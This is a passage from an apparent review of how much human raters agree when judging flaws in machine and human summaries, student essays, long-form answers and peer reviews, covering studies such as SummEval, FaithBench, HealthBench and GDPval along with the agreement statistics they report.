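Some of the lowest agreement figures come from rating the coherence of a whole summary. Goyal and colleagues found an alpha of 0.19 for summaries of books. Crowd workers who rated short news summaries in a similar way had an alpha of 0.48. The book summaries ran to more than 500 words, and raters had to score each one with a single number from 1 to 5.

The ratings may not have been mainly about coherence. Goyal and colleagues compared them with the errors marked in the same summaries and found that language errors, such as bad grammar and repetition, correlated more strongly with the overall score (−0.34) than coherence errors did (−0.26). Abrupt scene changes had almost no effect on the score, though they are one of the clearest differences between machine-written and human-written summaries.

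Asking for particular errors raised agreement, but by much more for some errors than for others. The full study covered 150 summaries of books and films, and three of 11 trained crowd workers marked each one. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.69 for characters who appear without an introduction, 0.30 for abrupt scene changes, 0.13 for inconsistencies and 0.10 for references to something the summary had not mentioned. The three experts agreed more on all four, but their alpha for scene changes was still only 0.57.

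A rater can spot an unintroduced character by checking whether the name has come up before. Deciding whether a reference needs more background requires guessing what a reader will be able to work out. Goyal and colleagues found during training that each worker had a different threshold for when more background was needed.

Another reason for the low figures is that raters missed errors. The researchers compared one worker's marks with the combined marks of two others. The single worker found 71% of the unintroduced characters, 36% of the scene changes and 17% of the unexplained references that the other two had marked. The others' marks are not a perfect standard, but the researchers also observed that, except for unintroduced characters, workers left many errors unmarked.

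### One person, the same summary twice

Raters sometimes disagree with themselves. *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues, 2012) measured this using duplicate summaries from the Text Analysis Conference, an evaluation exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams could enter two versions of a summarizer, and the two sometimes produced identical summaries. One assessor scored all the summaries on a topic, and so rated the same text twice without being told, usually with 40 to 50 other summaries between the copies.

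In 2011 there were about 60 such pairs per assessor. The assessors' alpha with themselves ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability, the score closest to coherence, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for responsiveness, a separate overall score. Some of these assessors could not reliably reproduce their own verdict on an identical text, so it would be wrong to attribute all disagreement between two people to differences of opinion.

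Content scores were steadier, at 0.87 to 0.98. The assessors used the Pyramid method, a forerunner of the Atomic Content Unit protocol, looking for listed pieces of content and adding up the weights of those they found. But Owczarzak and colleagues warn that an assessor can pick out different content each time and still get the same total. When they checked the selections more directly, one assessor who was among the most consistent on readability was rather inconsistent at selecting content.

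The assessors' inconsistency had little effect on the ranking of summarizers. When the researchers dropped all the topics scored by the two least consistent assessors, the rank correlation between the old and new orderings was at least 0.94. The conference averaged each system's scores over many topics and spread the topics among the assessors.

### Summaries by newer models

Language models now write more fluently than the systems in most of these studies, so raters might agree less about the errors that remain. The best evidence for this is from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which collected 660 summaries that ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote of short passages. Most of the 11 raters were experts in detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a source does not support. Two raters, and usually three, read each summary.

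In the first round, the raters worked alone, and their agreement (alpha) was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences but were encouraged to keep their judgments if they felt confident. After that discussion, alpha was 0.75 for summaries labeled either fully consistent or clearly and harmfully wrong. It was 0.68 when the researchers counted "benign" additions, which are missing from the passage but supported by general knowledge, as consistent. It fell to 0.58 when they added a third class for "questionable" cases, where the answer may depend on whom you ask.

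The first-round alpha near 0 among specialists came from summaries that were not typical. Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, to avoid spending experts' time on obvious errors. Some of the passages came from sets designed to trick models. The values of 0.58 to 0.75 don't measure independent agreement, because the raters had talked to each other.

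Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 report much higher agreement. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers per language compared model outputs, including dialogue summaries, with deliberately edited versions. Their average kappa was 0.83. For *LongNovel* (2026), two raters checked 204 summaries of long English and Chinese fiction, and their agreement was 0.902. For *PerHalluEval* (2025), three raters per item checked 4,000 Persian summaries meant to contain a hallucination, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.91.

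Raters in all three studies had easier tasks than the *FaithBench* raters. In the first two, they saw a flawed text beside a sound one, so the difference between the texts showed them where to look. Language models had also written many of the errors on purpose. *LongNovel* counts any summary with a consistency score of 3 or more out of 5 as free of hallucination, so one with a minor problem can count as sound.

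The Persian figure has the weakness described in the previous section: AC1 stays high when almost every item gets the same label. In this case, 98% of the summaries had flags from at least two of the three raters. Three people who each flagged 95% of the summaries at random, without reading them, would have an AC1 of about 0.90.

These studies can't settle whether agreement has fallen. Agreement was lowest on the hardest summaries and highest on the planted errors, so the choice of material could account for the whole difference. The latest benchmarks also don't necessarily contain summaries from the latest models. The unedited summaries in *LongNovel* come from GPT-4o and two smaller models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. A fair test would give the same raters old and new summaries of the same articles, with the same instructions and without discussion, but none of these studies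 did that.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines cases in which language models disagreed with human labels about hallucinations. The people who adjudicated these cases mostly sided with the models, especially when a model had explained its reasons and pointed to the words in question. The original raters may have missed subtle errors, but the detailed explanations may also have swayed the adjudicators. The adjudicators also often disagreed with each other, which the paper attributes partly to different ideas of what a hallucination is.

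### The values side by side

Definitions also differ between studies. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, compare how two studies define factual consistency. One definition also covers whether a summary reproduces all the facts accurately, while the other excludes personal and social statements. Dai and colleagues add that an "expert" in this literature is usually someone with experience in summarization or language processing, rather than someone who writes or reads such summaries for work.

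Few of the values in the table can therefore be ranked against each other. Two values are roughly comparable only if they use the same coefficient and unit and come from a similar mix of sound and flawed texts.

| Study | Texts and raters | What raters judged | Agreement | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | | | | |
| Durmus and colleagues | News summaries; crowd workers | Sentences | 70% to 95% of votes in the majority | Not corrected for chance |
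| Krishna and colleagues | Summaries of stories; 3 screened freelancers | Clauses | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 | Every clause counts equally |
| Krishna and colleagues | Summaries of biomedical articles; 3 screened freelancers | Clauses | Fleiss' kappa 0.53 | Less even mix of labels than for the stories |
| Krishna and colleagues, qualification test | Altered story summaries; crowd workers, then freelancers | Clauses | Fleiss' kappa 0.15 and 0.71 | Half of the clauses had planted errors |
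| Zhang and colleagues | 1,600 extractive news summaries; 2 trained raters | Whether the summary misleads | Both flagged 79 of the 149 that either flagged | Second look with the partner's answer in view |
| Bao and colleagues | 660 summaries; 2 or 3 raters, mostly experts | Whole summaries, from marked spans | Alpha as low as 0 alone, 0.58 to 0.75 after discussion | Hard cases only |
| *PerHalluEval* | 4,000 Persian summaries; 3 raters | Whole summaries | AC1 0.91 | Almost all flagged as flawed |
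| *Halluverse-M^3* | Edited answers and dialogue summaries; 2 native speakers per language | Edited text beside the original | Cohen's kappa 0.83 on average | Planted errors; includes texts that are not summaries |
| *LongNovel* | 204 summaries of fiction; 2 raters | Flawed summary beside a sound one | 0.902 | Pairs; many planted errors |
| **Missing content** | | | | |
| Liu and colleagues | News and dialogue summaries; 3 crowd workers | Presence of a listed fact | Alpha 0.75 | Others had chosen the facts |
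| **Coherence** | | | | |
| Goyal and colleagues | 100 long summaries; 3 crowd workers | Whole summaries, scored 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.19 | Scores partly reflect grammar |
| Goyal and colleagues | Book and film summaries; 3 crowd workers, or 3 experts on 10 book summaries | Sentences, from marked errors | Alpha 0.59 and 0.77 | The experts were authors of the paper |
| Owczarzak and colleagues | Identical summaries; one assessor, twice | Readability | Alpha 0.52 to 0.87 | Agreement with oneself |

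### What raises agreement, and what drops out

Raters agree more when they judge smaller units, partly because they no longer have to weigh five good sentences against one bad one or say how serious an error is. But a summary's overall score still depends on how much each clause counts. Krishna and colleagues give every clause the same weight, though they acknowledge that some matter more than others, especially in medicine. A summary that gets a patient group wrong therefore loses no more points than one that gets a minor detail wrong.

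Raters who check a summary in small units can also miss flaws that arise from how sentences combine. Each part of the Everest summary comes straight from the article, so a rater who checks the parts one at a time could accept all of them. Read together, though, the parts falsely suggest that the climbers died cleaning up trash. Raters also miss omissions this way, because an omission leaves no clause to check.

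Clause-by-clause rating takes a lot of time, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters could judge only some of the clauses. With a random half of the clauses, the summary scores kept much the same order as with all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. The researchers concede that this may fail for summaries with very few errors. If a summary has one false clause, a rater who reads half of the clauses has a 50% chance of not seeing it.

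A narrower question raises agreement by leaving raters fewer difficult decisions. In the football example, they no longer decide what matters about the match, only whether the summary mentions the goalkeeper. *FEQA* first removed sentences that too many workers found meaningless. This made the second question, about faithfulness, clearer, but it also excluded sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea" from the measure of agreement, even though a reader would certainly call that a flaw. *FEQA* also left out sentences copied whole from the source. Raters would probably have found these easy, so leaving them out probably lowered agreement.

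The evidence that showing raters the relevant source passages helps them is weak. Krishna and colleagues had freelancers check 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses from summaries of the science fiction stories, each with no highlighting, with passages highlighted by a program, or with passages the researchers had picked by hand. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with either kind. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 without highlights, 0.64 with the program's and 0.63 with the hand-picked ones. The highlights saved time on the first five clauses of a summary, where the median time per clause fell from 116 seconds to 85 with the program's highlights and 60 with the hand-picked ones. After that, the raters knew the story and needed less help.

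Highlights help a rater confirm a clause, since one supporting sentence is enough. To reject a clause as unsupported, the rater has to check that nothing in the story supports it, which a few highlighted sentences can't show. Most of the freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they had needed to read the whole source, and that they searched it for keywords when the highlights did not support a clause. Krishna and colleagues advise against relying on highlights alone because this could bias raters' judgment. If every rater reads only the same few sentences, they may well agree that a clause is unsupported when the support is elsewhere in the story.

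## How much do readers agree about flaws in essays and long answers?

Readers can compare a summary with its source, but a student essay often has none, so they have to judge it by their own standards. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen, using nine possible grades. The readers were distinguished people from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers wanted to see how much opinions differ when nobody controls the grading, so they didn't try to make the readers agree.

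Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about 10% of the variation in another's.

The spread of grades makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because one eccentric reader among the 53 is enough to add another grade to a paper's list. If everyone had graded at random, about 98% of the papers would have received all nine grades. The correlation doesn't depend on the number of readers in this way, and it is still low.

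Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or to the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, they found a substantial core of agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought", groups of readers with similar standards. These groups did not simply match the readers' professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

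An earlier study gives weaker support for such schools. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analyzed how 20 readers' grades for 38 essays correlated. They found considerable general agreement and three weak groups of readers, though they said the groups might be due to chance.

Even when individual readers agree only weakly, the average of many readers' grades can be reliable. If two readers typically correlate at 0.31, the standard formula for averaged scores predicts that the mean grades of one panel of 53 would correlate at about 0.96 with those of another similar panel. For panels of two, the predicted correlation is only 0.47, so a student whose essay has one or two readers gets a much less reliable grade. The same was true of summarizers, whose average scores were stable even though raters disagreed about individual summaries.

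### Giving credit for close scores

Ordinary kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as different as a 1 and a 4. Researchers who study essay scoring therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of the distance between the scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that got score $i$ from the first reader and $j$ from the second. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two readers' scores were paired at random. The fraction compares the average squared gap between the readers' scores on the same essay with the average squared gap under random pairing. The statistic is 1 when the readers' scores are identical and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

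Suppose two readers score 100 essays from 1 to 4, and each reader uses the available scores equally often.

| Scores in use | Disagreements | Same score | Ordinary kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | One point apart on 40 essays | 60% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Three points apart on 20 essays | 80% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 2 and 3 only | One point apart on 40 essays | 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

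The first pair of readers gives different scores to 40% of the essays, but their coefficient is still 0.84 because the disagreements are small compared with the range in essay quality. The third pair disagrees as often and by as much, but its essays are all of middling quality, so the coefficient falls to 0.20. A high coefficient may therefore show only that the collection contained some very good and some very bad essays. It doesn't show that readers could reliably tell similar essays apart.

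Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences behaves in much the same way. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports it for people who scored student responses in critical online reasoning, one criterion at a time. The paper also reports intraclass correlations, another coefficient for numerical scores, ranging from 0.586 to 0.957, and describes most of them as good to excellent.

That intraclass correlation measures the reliability of the raters' average score, and it leaves out constant differences in harshness between raters. If three raters scored each response, the equivalent range for a single rater is about 0.32 to 0.88. The bottom of that range is almost the same as the median correlation in the 1961 study, even though these raters had written criteria.

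### The same score for different reasons

Suppose a rubric gives an essay up to five points for organization and five for evidence. Reader A gives it 4 for organization but 2 for evidence, because it cites nothing for its main claim. Reader B accepts the evidence and gives it 4, but gives organization 2 because he can't follow the order of the paragraphs. Both totals are 6. If every essay were scored this way, the readers would agree perfectly on totals, even though each would reject the other's main criticism.

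Readers can also agree about a flaw but score it differently. Two readers may both notice that an essay's third paragraph doesn't support its conclusion, but one may deduct one point and the other three. A low agreement coefficient for scores therefore doesn't prove that the readers saw different flaws.

According to Thompson's *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, English teachers can agree consistently when they sort papers quickly by general impression, but researchers do not know which qualities the teachers are responding to.

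Breland and Jones (1982), in *Perceptions of Writing Skills*, tried to find out which characteristics of an essay most influence judgments of its quality. They took a random sample of 806 essays from more than 80,000 written for a College Board examination in December 1979. In September 1980, readers went through the sample again, using a list of 20 writing characteristics. This design can show which characteristics go with high scores across hundreds of essays, but not which of them led a particular reader to mark down a particular essay.

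Scoring each criterion separately reveals some of these differences. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, agreement on the same criterion varied considerably across four economics tasks. Agreement about the response's conclusion was extremely low in a task on nudging, but comparable with the other criteria in the other three tasks. The paper suggests that the raters may have had different standards for the conclusion in the nudging task. On another criterion in that task, rater B differed from rater A but not from rater C. A total score could hide both problems, because disagreements on different criteria may cancel out.

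### Several ways to correct one sentence

Even in grammar, two teachers can notice the same mistakes and correct them differently. If a learner writes, "He suggested me to buy many furnitures," one teacher might change it to "He advised me to buy a lot of furniture," and another to "He suggested that I buy many pieces of furniture." Both versions are good English, and both correct the same two mistakes.

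For the first mistake, however, the teachers marked different words. One replaced "suggested" and kept "me to buy", and the other did the opposite. A program that compares the marked words finds no overlap, and one that compares the whole sentences finds two different answers. If the first teacher's version is the only answer key, the second teacher's correction looks wrong.

The teachers here agree fully that the sentence has an error, partly on where the error is, and not at all on how to fix it, so the level of agreement depends on which of these the researcher asks about.

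Some sentences are wrong only under one reading. "Teachers should be patient" is correct if the writer means teachers in general, but it should be "The teachers should be patient" if the writer means particular people. A reader who can't tell which the writer meant may add the article, delete it or leave the sentence alone. Even good readers will sometimes disagree about whether there is an error, because the sentence doesn't contain the information they need.

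Collecting several corrections of each sentence reduces the problem, because a correction then counts as acceptable if it matches any of them. But each added version makes a match more likely, so figures from studies with different numbers of correctors aren't comparable. A valid correction that nobody wrote would still count as wrong.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Judging long answers can take subject knowledge. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers who had at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields and had worked in it. For each field, they took 20 questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for questions to historians. Each expert compared two answers to a question, chose the better one and explained why in a paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote one of the answers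 in some pairs, and people wrote both in the rest.

Four fields had more than one expert. Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 among three historians, 0.52 among three biologists, 0.50 between two physicists and 0.40 between two economists. Across these fields, two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. Each kappa comes from only 20 pairs of answers, which is too few to conclude that historians agree more than economists do. If chance agreement was about half, one more shared choice would have raised kappa for the economists or physicists by 0.1.

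Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree in this way even when each has evaluated the answers properly. A long answer can be correct but incomplete, or complete but hard to follow, and experts weigh these properties differently. The researchers therefore recommend asking experts about particular properties instead of overall quality.

Their examples also show that a preference vote can leave out much of an expert's judgment. One question was why people go bald on the top of the head but not on the sides. An expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that described a single theory, but added that both had missed genetics. The recorded vote favors the first answer without showing that it has a serious omission. If a second expert had voted the same way and thought the answer complete, the two would still count as agreeing.

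Experienced professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time when they compared work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the public set has 220 tasks. If we ignore ties and assume that either piece of work was equally likely to win, 71% is a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.42.

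The researchers sorted the graders' detailed reasons to find out why models' work lost. The most common reason was formatting for GPT-5 and failure to follow instructions for Claude, Gemini and Grok. But the 71% measures only how often graders agreed on which work was better, not whether they agreed on why. Two graders who preferred the same report would count as agreeing even if one chose it because its calculations were right and the other because it looked better.

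The graders may also have recognized which model produced some of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who liked or disliked the same model might then have agreed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

### Physicians judging one criterion

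HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating language models' answers in conversations about health, provides a large test of the recommendation to ask narrower questions. Physicians judged whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Each pairing of an answer with a criterion was a case, and usually two physicians judged each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

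Much of the remaining agreement is due to chance. The physicians labeled criteria "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree on about 35% of cases. The chance-corrected agreement is therefore about 0.36. Part of that agreement arises because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Two physicians who labeled at random at each criterion's usual rate, without reading the answers, would still score about 0.16.

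A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Graders disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. Other physicians had tagged some of the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty, and of what kind. The graders split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. They split on 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. This makes sense if the criterion is about the answer and not the disease. Two physicians may agree that an answer describes an open medical question fairly, but disagree about what it should have said to a patient who never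 mentioned their age or medication.

These tags still explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tested medical specialty, wording and several other features, and none explained much.

They describe the 81.8% of variation in labels that is not due to the physician or the criterion as noise within and between physicians. This is too pessimistic, because their statistical model has no separate term for the case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, the difference counts toward the 81.8%, even if every physician agrees on both answers. Going by the disagreement rate, roughly a fifth of all the variation in labels comes from such differences between cases. Most of the 81.8% still seems to be disagreement, but we can't tell how much of it is carelessness because no physician judged the same case twice.

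*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) also found low agreement on narrow questions. Two annotators judged each batch of long medical answers on several criteria. Their agreement was slight to fair in the first two batches and fairly low in the last two.

### Does the answer state the claim?

An even narrower question is whether a long answer states a particular claim. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts' agreement on this question had an alpha of 0.53, and 0.49 when they chose among three labels. Before the study, the researchers set thresholds of 0.80 and 0.667 for calling an automatic judge adequate, and the experts' own agreement was below both.

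Crowd workers agreed at 0.75 when Liu and colleagues asked them whether a summary contained a given fact. The lower figure for experts doesn't show that they are worse at this, because a scientific answer can spread a claim over several paragraphs, or state it with a condition that one reader considers essential and another ignores. The two studies also used different texts and claims, so comparing them can't show how much length matters.

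Two automatic judges agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. The mean kappa between a judge and an expert was 0.59 for one judge and 0.55 for the other, compared with 0.48 between two experts. If two experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they will agree with each other on 68%, while a judge that is always right will agree with each of them on 80%. A judge that is right less often can still agree with the experts more than they agree with each other if it shares some of their mistakes, so the result doesn't require superhuman judgment. The paper describes the result as alignment with a noisy panel and does not claim that the judges are better.

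At the other extreme, *MKA* (2026) reports 99.8% agreement between raters who independently judged professional tasks as pass or fail on set criteria. All three raters agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. The 99.8% figure is not corrected for chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Raters answering at random would agree this often only if about 99.9% of all verdicts were passes, or 99.9% were fails.

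The measure is GDPval's, adapted to pass or fail verdicts, and the GDPval experts reached only 71% agreement. The difference probably comes from what the raters were asked. Whoever writes a criterion such as "the report gives total sales for each region" has already decided what matters, as with the lists of facts for summaries, so the rater only has to check whether the report meets it.

### Giving a score and accepting one

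Experts may also approve of a judgment they would not have made themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders gave partial credit to answers about business cases. Two graders' scores were within ten percentage points for only 46.7% of pairs, and an automatic grader's scores were within ten points of a human grader's in 40% of assignments.

After scoring independently, the experts reviewed the automatic grading and rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Many of the scores they accepted must have been more than ten points away from their own. They may have thought that several scores were defensible, which is reasonable for a business case, or they may have found it easier to approve a finished evaluation than to argue with it. In either case, the 96% measures how many scores the experts could tolerate and is weak evidence of whether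 they would have found the same flaws.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small, related experiment. It used two groups of questions, one judged by experts with knowledge specific to the question and the other by experts in a nearby field. From each group, researchers chose the ten questions where the expert and a language model disagreed most about a long answer. The experts then saw the disagreements about relevance highlighted and could keep or change their judgments.

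Experts deferred to the model more often when the topic was further from their specialty. The paper attributes this to the model's reasons clarifying details that these experts did not know. If so, their second judgments were better than their first. But people who know less about a topic are also less able to notice when a plausible reason is wrong, and the experiment had no independent answer key to show whether the model's reasons had corrected the experts or misled them.

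### Experts criticizing experts

In peer review, experts criticize long technical texts, and other experts can judge those criticisms. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, built a dataset called ReviewCritique from 380 reviews of 100 language processing papers submitted to two leading AI conferences. Forty experienced researchers annotated the reviews and could choose papers close to their own expertise. They read the original submission, all the reviews and the authors' replies, then marked each sentence of a review as deficient or not.

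A sentence was deficient if the reviewer misread the paper, made a factual error or claimed a weakness without evidence, or if the sentence was unconstructive, overly subjective or offensive. A deficient sentence can therefore still make a valid criticism. For example, "This work misses some related work" may be true, but it would still count as deficient because the reviewer names no missing work.

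In their final labels, the annotators marked 6.3% of the sentences as deficient, and 72% of the reviews had at least one such sentence. The most common problems were misunderstanding the paper (23% of deficient sentences), overlooking something the paper states (20%), and lacking subject knowledge (18%). So even reviewers chosen by leading conferences quite often criticize a paper for a flaw it doesn't have, and in many of these cases anyone can check the criticism against the paper.

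Two annotators marked the reviews of each paper without seeing each other's work. A senior researcher then settled conflicts by removing or rewriting unconvincing annotations. Du and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed before this step. A kappa would have shown how difficult the judgments were, whereas raw agreement would have shown little because deficient sentences are rare.

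Without such a figure, the scores of language models on the same task are hard to interpret. The best model's marks matched the final labels with an average F1 of only 0.22, but a second experienced researcher working alone might not have scored high either. The models also marked many sentences that the two annotators had not, and some of those may have had real deficiencies.

### Which flaws reach usable agreement?

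The table lists the closest available figures for single judgments of essays and long texts. The values marked "about" were calculated from the published percentages.

| What readers judged | Study | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether work passes a set criterion | *MKA* | 99.8% | |
| Whether an answer states a claim | *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | | Alpha 0.53 |
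| Which of two answers is better | Xu and colleagues | 80% | Fleiss' kappa 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Which piece of professional work is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | About 0.42, leaving ties aside |
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion | Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% of cases without a split | About 0.36 |
| Overall quality of a student paper | Diederich and colleagues | | Median correlation 0.31 |

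Only the first row clearly shows enough agreement to rely on one reader's verdict. None of the coefficients reaches 0.67, the lower limit for tentative conclusions in content analysis. Some criteria for student writing may reach it, but agreement on the same criterion can vary widely between tasks.

The physicians' judgments show that readers can disagree even when asked about a single criterion. Asking about one criterion helps most when it names something the reader can find in the text. Three language models, by majority vote, classified about 70% of the HealthBench criteria as normative, meaning that they call for a judgment of what is appropriate. Disagreement was higher when the wording was more normative, but wording and the lengths of the criterion and the answer together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to resolve it.

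Some omissions in long answers are easier to judge than others. A reader can check whether a report contains a required figure, but it is harder to say whether a medical answer should have asked the patient for more information. Of the seven groups of HealthBench criteria, those on seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%, compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging. These rates aren't corrected for chance, so part of the difference may come from how often the answers met each kind of criterion.

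Misreadings of a source should be easier to settle, because raters can check the source. ReviewCritique offers some indirect evidence. Three leading language models of the time found between 47% and 74% of the sentences that the annotators had marked as misunderstandings, but only 10% to 20% of those in a category called "writing", where the reviewer had praised the paper's writing and the annotator thought it needed to be clearer.

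That category has only 20 sentences, and the models generally praised how papers were written, so the gap may reflect their leniency. The category's definition is also a problem, because when one experienced researcher finds a paper clear and another does not, the dataset records the difference as the reviewer's error.

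## Do experts and crowd workers find the same flaws?

Du and colleagues had forty experienced researchers check peer reviews. Most projects can't afford that, so they hire crowd workers and hope that combining several cheap judgments will produce a good one. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers and experts rate the same summaries, so their data show how well this works.

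Sixteen models each summarized 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every one of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency of the individual sentences, and relevance, meaning the choice of important content. This produced 12,800 sets of scores. The crowd workers were Mechanical Turk users with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. The experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis.

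The crowd workers agreed with each other more than the experts did in their first round, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41. Both values are too low for even tentative conclusions by the stricter convention, but on this evidence alone the crowd would be the better choice. Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each group's scores for each summary and found a correlation close to 0 between the two sets of averages. A high score from the crowd was therefore no indication of what the experts thought.

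Random error is unlikely to explain this. If the groups had judged the same qualities and differed only by chance, alphas of 0.49 and 0.41 would imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the average of five workers and the average of three experts. The workers seem to have agreed about something other than what the experts judged. Raters can therefore agree moderately well with each other even when their ratings have no measurable correlation with those of people who know the task better.

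It isn't clear what the workers agreed about. Their scores were similar for all four qualities, and Fabbri and colleagues suspect that an overall impression influenced each score. That impression may have come from how interesting the news story was or from the summary's length, which strongly influenced raters' general preferences in the study by Liu and colleagues.

Experts and crowd workers gave different scores to summaries of an article about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One summary says that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd gave it 3.4. Another says that the incident was caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, because its facts were right. The crowd gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

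Fabbri and colleagues say the workers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. But 2.8 is the lowest score the crowd gave any of the three summaries on any quality, so the workers probably noticed the repetition and marked the summary down on every quality. They could therefore agree with a critique that called the summary unfaithful, even though the real flaw was in the wording.

Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, plotted the crowd's average scores against the experts' and also saw no relationship. Their plot supports the calculation but is not new evidence, because it uses the same ratings. Like other researchers, they used only the three experts' scores as the "human judgment" against which they tested automatic evaluators.

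### Did the experts correct mistakes or settle on a rule?

The experts went over their scores in a second round, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. An expert had to check any score that was more than two points away from a colleague's if the other two experts were within a point of each other. If the scores were far apart in any other pattern, all three experts checked theirs. They could see each other's first scores while checking.

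Some experts may have realized they had missed a false statement, while others may have moved their scores toward their colleagues' to end an awkward disagreement. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could pull scores toward the average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

The procedure made an expert reconsider a score that differed from the other two, even if that expert was right. Suppose two experts had missed the word "manhole" and given that summary a 5 for consistency, while the third had noticed it and given a 2. Only the third would have had to reconsider, and if they gave in, all three would have given a 5 to a summary with a false sentence. A lone score is probably wrong more often than not, but alpha rises when the expert changes it to match the others, whether or not it was wrong.

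After the second round, the experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. This fits the idea that they were correcting oversights, since a colleague can more easily point out a false statement than prove that a detail is unimportant. But the evidence is weak, because the experts had also disagreed most about these qualities in the first round.

Asking the experts to rescore the disputed summaries without seeing anyone's scores would give better evidence. If they had simply missed something, many should change their minds. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) did something similar in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. Two of the English teachers who had rated short stories rescored 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier score, which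 the researchers attribute to honest lapses.

The teachers then discussed the stories on which they still disagreed and reached a consensus on 80% of them. In some cases, a teacher had lacked general knowledge needed to follow the story. In others, the teachers had to decide whether slang that suited the story should count as bad grammar. Learning a missing fact can correct a judgment, but agreeing on how to treat slang only sets a shared rule. The remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness. The teachers' second round therefore involved both correcting judgments and agreeing on rules, and the experts' second round in *SummEval* probably did too.

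Experts may also change a score because they rate inconsistently, so a fuller test would include undisputed summaries and some with planted flaws. Researchers could also invent scores and attribute them to a colleague. If the experts moved toward a wrong score as readily as toward a right one, they would be conforming. Experts who had taken no part in the discussion could then rate the same texts. If the revised scores predicted their ratings no better than the original scores did, the first group would probably have settled on a convention of its own.

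### Stories written by people and by GPT-2

The main experiment by Karpinska and colleagues provides a way to check raters without relying on agreement. They collected 200 stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer. GPT-2 tended to wander from the prompt, so competent raters should generally have scored its stories lower than the human ones.

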